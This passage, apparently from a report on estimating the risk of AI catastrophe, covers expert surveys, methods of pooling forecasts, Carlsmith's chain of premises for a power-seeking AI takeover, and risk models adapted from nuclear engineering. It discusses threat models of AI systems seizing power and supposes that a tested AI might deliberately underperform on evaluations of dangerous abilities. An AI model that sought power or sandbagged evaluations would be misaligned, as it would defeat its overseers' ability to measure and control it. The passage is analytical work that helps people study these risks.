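The last two rows apply the hazard-rate formula to the periods up to 2030, from 2031 to 2050, and from 2051 to 2100. The results are approximate because the median expert for one date may not be the median expert for another. If progress is rapid, the implied annual risk stays about the same until 2050 and then halves. If progress is slow, it peaks between 2031 and 2050, as it would if the experts expected dangerous systems to arrive later.

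The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every other path to catastrophe, so their answers depend on what counts as "caused by AI". Others thought the main dangers that do not involve AI were also large.

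In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035, most likely through a cyberattack or errors in critical infrastructure.

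The superforecasters' higher figure shows that they are not always less worried about AI. They also expected faster progress on software, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their low figures in the 2022 tournament were for far larger harms.

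The ninth round also covered a possible route to lock-in. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's index of democracy. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. People will be able to check whether this step towards lock-in happens, but it would not be lock-in itself, because an authoritarian government can fall.

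The experts were estimating the risk in two whole scenarios, which could differ in more than the speed of AI progress. A world with rapid progress may also be one where companies race each other and governments fail to regulate them, and slowing the technology would not necessarily remove those dangers. The forecasts therefore do not show that a slowdown would cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

They also don't give a single overall risk, because that requires the probability of each scenario. If these are the only two scenarios, a 21% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 0.21 × 10% + 0.79 × 2%, or about 3.7%, and a 60% chance gives 6.8%. The panel's first report seemed to provide the missing probabilities. It originally said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, 28% to slow progress, and the rest to a moderate scenario.

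The institute had asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality, so their answers were not those probabilities. Experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose one expert thinks the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". She answers 23%, although she sees no chance of a majority choosing it. Another expects clear evidence, with 90% choosing "rapid" if AI advances rapidly and 5% if it does not. If he thinks there is a 21% chance that AI will advance rapidly, he also answers 23%.

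Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not affect the 10% and 2% figures, because panellists estimated those directly in the ninth round, but weighting them by 23% and 28% would not give the panel's view. The slow scenario, in which AI merely assists, has also become harder to believe since the panel answered, because METR found in November 2026 that public models could complete some 27-hour software tasks.

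### Who ends up in the sample

Several people who work on AI have given far higher estimates than any of these medians. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the risk at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). A safety researcher at Anthropic gave more than 10% over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high".

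These estimates differ in their time frames and conditions as well as in size. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time limit when he used the 50% figure in an interview. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming that governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down. If the annual risk is constant, Turner's estimate means about 4% a year and Williams's about 33%. Irving's cannot be converted to an annual risk without a time limit, because 50% could result from 0.5% a year for 139 years or 13% a year for five.

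Public estimates show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is. Reporters choose whom to quote, and a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% rarely makes a headline. Alarmed people also have more reason to speak publicly. On the other hand, employees may hesitate to say that their company's product might kill everyone.

Surveys have the same problem in a milder form. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the high estimates of its Harvard audience partly to who chose to attend. Among 59 people who had signed up for a 2026 summit on existential security, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but people who think the risk is negligible do not usually go to such meetings.

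The direction of the bias is less obvious for AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make their forecast dates too early. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. She told Scientific American that the people who reply may be more junior or more eager to be heard. The survey also left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might worry more about present harms. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' seniority made little difference to how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was. This weakens Mitchell's concern about junior researchers, but not her concern about people who are eager to be heard.

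Choosing panellists individually avoids some of this. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruits people for their standing in a field, and 41 of its first 76 computer scientists were professors. In the early rounds, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to by chance. The questions were about AI progress, not catastrophe, but a person's profession still seems to affect their forecasts less than whether they came to the subject because they were already worried.

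*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of researchers said somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic, though stopping was not among the options. Opinion may have shifted, or the two surveys may have reached different people. We can't infer from these preferences how probable researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may favour a pause because they see little harm in delay, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they expect a rival country to carry on.

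### Combining the answers

The health ministry still has five numbers: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is the middle one, 5%. The mean is their sum divided by five, or 15.2%.

A third method combines odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so the five probabilities become odds of roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.042. This converts back to a probability of 0.042/1.042, or about 4.0%.

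The choice of method has therefore changed the answer almost fourfold without any change in what the panel believes. Changing one person's answer shows how the methods differ:

| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 15.2% | 1.0% |

The mean makes sense if the ministry thinks that one panellist has the right model but cannot tell which one. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the ordinary rules of probability give the mean as the overall probability. The ministry should then not ignore the panellist who said 50%, who is as likely to be right as any of the others. The weakness of the mean is that a single alarmist can add ten percentage points or more to it, while a single extreme sceptic can hardly lower it.

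The median suits large surveys, where some respondents misread the question, type an extra zero or exaggerate to make a point. It is a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention, because it stays the same whether the most worried two-fifths of a panel say 6% or 96%.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice when panellists are about equally skilled and each has thought seriously about very small probabilities. It is sensitive to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which barely affects the mean. It also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so everyone should double their odds. The ministry gets 7.8% whether it doubles the pooled odds or has the panellists update before pooling their answers. With the mean, it gets 26% the first way and 22% the second. But a single answer of zero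 makes the geometric mean zero, so an organiser has to decide what to do with people who say a catastrophe is impossible.

Published figures often don't show how the individual answers were combined. The 5% from the 2023 survey is a median, and the mean of the same answers is more than three times as high. To get the 2047 date, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a new analysis of the data with open-source code, so anyone who prefers another method can try it.

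All three methods also treat each panellist as an independent source, which may be wrong. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question from the 2023 survey and got an estimate of about 10%. The paper warns that the models' answers are not independent, because they probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts. Another 241 models trained on the same text would add almost no information.

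People copy each other too. If the ministry learns that the panellists who said 20% and 50% both relied on the same argument, it could first average those two estimates to get 35%, then average that with the other three. The mean falls from 15.2% to 10.3%. To do this, an organiser has to ask for reasons as well as numbers.

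## Building a model of how a catastrophe would happen

A panel's forecast gives a probability without showing how the catastrophe would come about. Decomposition is an attempt to supply both. A forecaster splits the path to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three steps:

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)**

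The rule is exact, so any error comes from the probabilities people put into it or from catastrophes that happen in some other way. Two people who reach different totals can also use it to find the step they disagree about.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) set out the best-known argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns a takeover by 2070 by AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate model of what power over people would let them achieve.

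| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
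| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He put the third premise no higher than 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of humans losing control everywhere.

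In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Fairly small changes would be enough, since raising the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises from 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60% takes the product from 5% to 14%. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

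### What can go wrong with a chain

The fifth premise asks about a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. People find it hard to imagine such a world properly. The damage would be evidence that companies deploy unsafe systems and that governments fail to stop them, so someone who answers with today's world in mind may give too low a figure. (The error could also go the other way, if the damage frightened governments into acting.)

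Another reason long chains tend to give low answers is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose a forecaster never goes above 90%, even for things that are certain. A chain of ten steps that are all certain then gets a probability of at most 0.9^10, or 35%, and a chain of twenty gets at most 12%.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. A system might gain control by persuasion, or by managing property that people had legally given it, without first doing $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound for takeovers by 2070, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. He excludes deliberate misuse of AI. If two independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening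 is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

He replies to the complaint about long chains by saying that short ones have the opposite fault. Someone asked directly about a takeover may picture one vivid story and never notice how many things it requires. He also reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak check, because he was already used to his earlier figures.

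*'Dissolving' AI Risk* provides a somewhat better comparison. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about each step in a similar chain, assuming that someone builds the AI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The chain gave answers a fifth to a quarter lower, a small difference compared with the fortyfold range in Carlsmith's own sensitivity test.

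### Replacing single numbers with distributions

One forecaster may give a step a 50% probability because they think of it as a coin toss. Another may say 50% because they think the step is either nearly certain or nearly impossible, and they don't know which. Some modellers use probability distributions because a single number can't show this difference.

Take two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average for each is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. If the two uncertainties are independent, four combinations are equally likely:

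| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the products is still 25%, but the median is 9%. The mean is the right one to use because it is the probability of a catastrophe on a planet picked at random. If there were 400 planets, with 100 in each row, about 1, 9, 9 and 81 of them would suffer the catastrophe, a total of 100, or 25%. Someone who used the median would expect 36.

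Now suppose the uncertainties are perfectly correlated, so that both steps have a 10% probability or both have a 90% probability. The product is either 1% or 81%, and its mean rises to 41%. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities move together. Here that is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

A forecaster can reach 41% without calculating covariance by estimating the second step's probability given that the first has happened. If the first step happens, the chance that it was a 90% step rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, so the probability of both steps is 50% × 82%, or 41%. People who treat the steps as independent leave the second at 50% and get 25%, which omits about two-fifths of the risk.

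The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model using the software Analytica. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to assess his report. The reviewers' median estimate of the overall risk was about 9%. The model can also replace each probability with a distribution as wide as the spread of the reviewers' estimates. Doing this with Carlsmith's figures lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean.

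The lower median should not be reassuring, because the effect reverses when the chain describes survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if two safeguards both work, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of working. The median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%. A single estimate of 50% for each safeguard would give a risk of 75%, which is also the mean risk when the estimates are uncertain. Greater uncertainty now appears to increase the danger, although only the wording of the model has changed.

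The Analytica model treats the uncertainties about the six steps as independent, so its mean will be too low if the steps' probabilities tend to rise together. It also lets users combine the chain's estimate with broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster have failed. This helps address the worry that detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, but users have to choose the weights themselves.

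### Does the risk dissolve?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reaches a much more optimistic conclusion with the same kind of mathematics. Its author picked one survey respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, which the essay presents as the best estimate of the risk. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

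The essay's simulations do not justify 1.6% as an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The essay gives their ordinary mean as "perhaps around 15%", and with independent sampling that mean should in principle be close to the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the average answers. Nearly all of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using a different kind of average.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, and it works well for that question. The essay borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none, since that happens half the time. The spread matters here because the question is whether the number is zero. But suppose the coin decides whether AI is certain to destroy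 humanity or certain not to. The chance of catastrophe is then 50%, while the geometric mean of 100% and 0% is zero.

A geometric mean (of odds, at least) is a respectable way to pool opinions, which would be a reason to use it on each respondent's own overall estimate. A defender could answer that the simulations also represent opinions, not possible worlds, but each simulated result combines different people's answers, such as one person's view of the incentives and another's view of whether people could contain the system. One low answer is enough to make the product low, and each combination has several chances to include one.

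This also weakens the claim that the risk is probably below 3%. People who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others, and the essay describes its method as "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. Correlation may also explain part of the gap between 18.7% and the 23.2% that respondents gave directly, because multiplying the averages for each step leaves out the covariance between steps.

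The essay's advice is better than its headline. If the risk could be either very low or very high, finding out which is highly valuable because the right precautions differ. Respondents disagreed most about whether a misaligned system, once it could do great damage, would go on to disempower humanity. Respondents overall put the probability at 57%, and the self-described experts put it at 76%. Research on containment could therefore change more minds than research on whether companies will want to build such systems, which respondents considered 97% likely.

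### Borrowing from nuclear engineers

For decades, engineers have estimated the chance of disasters that had never happened. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to a 1975 study of US nuclear reactors, the first to use event trees and fault trees on a large scale. An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

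In 2025, researchers led by the organisation SaferAI adapted these tools to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks this gives about 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a small set that is plausible and representative.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the stages of an attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
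3. Estimate all of these without AI, using incident records and expert review.
4. Choose a test of AI ability that is relevant to each quantity.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would become if attackers had an AI that could do test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw a value for every quantity from the experts' distributions, calculate the yearly loss, and repeat many times. This is Monte Carlo simulation, and it produces a range of losses instead of one figure.

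A Bayesian network connects the parts of the model. It is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, so a higher test score changes the estimate for every stage it affects. Each simulated result uses a single expert's answers, rather than mixing answers from different experts as *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* does.

Suppose 100 criminal gangs each attack ten small firms a year. In each attack, the gang tries a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, and unpatched software, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the gang gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. It then has to spread through the network (40%) and lock the firm's files (30%), so an attack succeeds 5.3% of the time. If each successful attack costs the firm $200,000, the expected yearly loss is 100 × 10 × 0.053 × $200,000, or about $10.6 million.

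Now the gangs get an AI that writes better emails and saves them time. Phishing works 50% of the time, and each gang makes fifteen attempts. The chance of getting in rises to 60%, an attack succeeds 7.2% of the time, and the yearly loss doubles to $21.6 million, even though the AI doesn't help with the later stages. A firm could respond by training its staff to spot phishing or by making its network harder to move through, and it can use the model to compare the two.

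### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected yearly losses, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. Expected losses rose much further when the modellers assumed an AI that could do every task in their two sets of hacking tests. The best systems they used as a reference completed 55% of one set and 12.5% of the other, but models have advanced a good deal since then.

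Human experts supplied the estimates about AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The team approached 43 security specialists and nine agreed. Each had to provide up to 50 estimates, one for each of ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five security experts.

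In the scenario where the team could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The model multiplies the probabilities and quantities together, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The study's totals could therefore be far too low, unless the nine humans' estimates were too high.

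The apparent reduction in losses from AI in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, may partly result from the ranges used in the estimates. The simulated experts' responses suggested that the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which included a small chance of very large values. Leaving out those values lowers the mean even if the typical attack is no less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them for other experts to correct.

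There is some evidence that expert review catches bad estimates. As a test, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to an expert reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer and one scenario, but few surveys of AI risk have tried anything similar.

### Problems that remain open

The paper by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who were mostly worried about the weaknesses in Carlsmith's chain. Most current models still assume that many quantities are independent. But an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so when one stage of an attack becomes easier, the others should too. Correlations like this are hard to add to a model, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten quantities have 45. Experts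 can't sensibly estimate the correlation for each pair, and a more detailed model may look more accurate without being so.

Another common problem is that models leave out some routes to catastrophe. Engineers often account for these with a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens in some way the diagram doesn't show. Murray and colleagues set this to zero for simplicity. Their models also describe a fixed set of scenarios, so the workshop's participants thought such results might be lower bounds on the risk. Lower bounds can't show that a system is safe enough to release, though they can justify precautions.

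The risk models also go out of date, because defenders patch software after an attack, criminals switch to new methods, and a better AI may arrive before the experts have finished their estimates. Participants wanted updates whenever the evidence changes, such as when a new AI is released, though they doubted the field had enough people to keep up.

The hardest problem is checking the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI improves novices' performance on a hacking task and comparing that with the model's prediction.

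### Why misuse is easier to model than takeover

Ransomware gangs existed before language models, and analysts can estimate how many there are and what they earn. The stages of their attacks are listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. Because AI changes a process that people already understand, a modeller has to estimate only the change. There is much less data on biological attacks, but their rarity limits how high the rate without AI could be.

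An AI takeover can't happen without AI, so there is no baseline rate to compare against. There are also no past attempts to count, no agreed list of stages, and no record of how often defences work. The AI system being tested is also the potential attacker. If it deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, all estimates based on those tests will be too low, and averaging more experts' estimates won't help. Murray and colleagues nonetheless think their method can extend to loss of control, because such an event still has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. That is a good reason to diagram the steps, but the numbers in the diagram would still be opinions, much as Carlsmith's are.

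Gradual disempowerment fits this method even less well because it has no triggering event and its causes reinforce one another, creating loops that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

### Choosing between methods

In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed published estimates of existential hazards and compared the methods behind them. They assessed each method's rigour, handling of uncertainty, resource needs, and usefulness for communication and policy. They found no method that was best for every purpose. They also criticised people who study existential risk for often citing figures from poor applications of a method when better applications exist.

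Base rates are the best starting point where there is a long record, as with asteroid impacts. We can infer little from a short record. Eighty years without a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers would be unlikely (less than a 5% chance) only if the yearly risk had been above about 3.7%. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of 3%, which would make such a war almost certain within two centuries. Advanced AI has no record, which is why the two groups in the 2023 collaboration could start from such different precedents.

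Surveys are quick and can cover any threat, including ones that nobody knows how to model. But a median estimate of 5% gives a government no guidance on what to do, while a model gives some even when its total is unreliable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about expected damage and still rank the same precautions in the same order. In Carlsmith's chain, halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, provided the probabilities of the later premises stay the same. A government that accepted the chain but distrusted all six numbers could still look for the premise that would be cheapest to make less likely.

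## Checking whether long-range forecasts can be trusted

Researchers cannot yet compare forecasts for the year 2100 with what happened, so they instead check decades-old forecasts whose target dates have passed and short-range forecasts by the same people who estimate the long-range risks.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. The Brier score measures the error in a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability, f, and the outcome, x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

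**(f − x)²**

- A forecast of 90% for an event that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- A forecast of 90% for an event that doesn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still uninformative. Suppose one of ten countries is going to build a nuclear weapon. A forecaster who gives each country 10% is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.09, but can't tell which country to watch. A forecaster who gives 70% to the right country and 5% to each of the others averages about 0.011, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

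The Brier score is also a poor way to judge forecasts of rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and a person who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998, which is almost the same. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them much more clearly, at 4.6 and 9.2. This is why Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for existential threats.

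### Why old predictions teach so little

People have published long-range predictions for generations, but Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. He had searched for past forecasts that covered ten years or more and commissioned a new study of them.

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources Muehlhauser's researchers found had no figures for that year.

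Few of the forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Getting half of their predictions right would be a good record if they were 50% sure of each, but a poor one if they were 90% sure. The forecasts also usually weren't compared with those of a simple rival method, so a high success rate could mean only that the questions were easy. Nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts from even the best-known exercises, which gave participants little reason to try hard. And because the studies weren't controlled experiments, they could not show which methods had made some forecasts better than others.

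Even a sound study's results might not apply to other kinds of forecasts. Muehlhauser doubted that past forecasting exercises resembled the forecasts his own organisation needed for its grants, and they resemble forecasts of AI catastrophe even less.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The best evidence comes from a small side project in which Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 to forecast events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those periods ended in 2022. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test. The 1997 group also estimated how likely each of 40 borders or states was to change through secession, war or negotiation.

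Four of the 1988 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had eleven, plus nine experts on borders. The others were mostly well-educated generalists. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change.

| Topic and period | Questions ending in change | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Score for always saying "no change" |
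|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Averaged over the three periods, the nuclear experts scored 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, the experts scored 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092. Both groups still beat the "no change" rule on borders, so the 25-year forecasts contained some information, but expertise did not make them more accurate.

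The nuclear experts were better than the non-experts at telling which changes would happen, and did not simply predict more of them. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to the ones that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

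Tetlock and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the difference is that building a bomb relies on well-understood science, while the causes of secession are not well understood. If so, expertise may help with the parts of AI forecasting with measurable inputs, such as computing power, but help much less with predicting how governments or AI systems will behave.

The study has serious weaknesses, which its authors list. The samples were small. Forecasters had about a minute for each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The questions covered things that change slowly, in what turned out to be a quiet period, and the authors admit that they designed the study to favour the forecasters. The five nuclear changes involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were each counted twice. The finding that experts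 can forecast 25 years ahead therefore depends on very few events.

The same people's forecasts of nuclear war show how much a track record can depend on a single event. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-experts gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). We have only one run of history to score, so we can't tell whether the risk was tiny or we were lucky.

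The better record also would not help anyone choose between the groups' longest forecasts, because they are nearly the same. For the hundred years to 2097, the experts forecast 40% and the non-experts 42%.

### What the 2022 tournament has shown so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct test because its participants forecast short-range outcomes as well as extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results.

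Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
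| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for the olympiad result has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. The experts were less wrong, but neither forecast would have been much use to a government.

These four results don't show that the AI experts should also be believed about extinction, which they considered about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The results are closely related, since one surprise, how fast language models improved, accounts for most of them. The experts also expected too much from other technologies. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters said 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. A person who expected every technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI progress well despite being wrong about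 carbon capture.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of risk.

This means neither side can yet cite its record as a reason to be believed about 2100. But 38 questions over three years are a weak test, so short-range skill may still be useful for judging long-range risk.

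Forecasters' errors about the speed of AI progress also need not change their long-range risk estimates much. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their estimated risk of extinction or collapse from 0.12% to about 0.13%, if their view of what such systems would do stayed the same. Unexpectedly fast progress should raise their estimate further only if they think faster progress makes AI more dangerous, as the institute's 2026 panel evidently did.

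Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, were less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than the trend rule. So a planner who wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years should start with the trend and a group median, and ask anyone whose forecast differs to explain why.

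The rules don't work for extinction, because a forecast of "no change" will be right every year until extinction happens, and then nobody will be left to record the error.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

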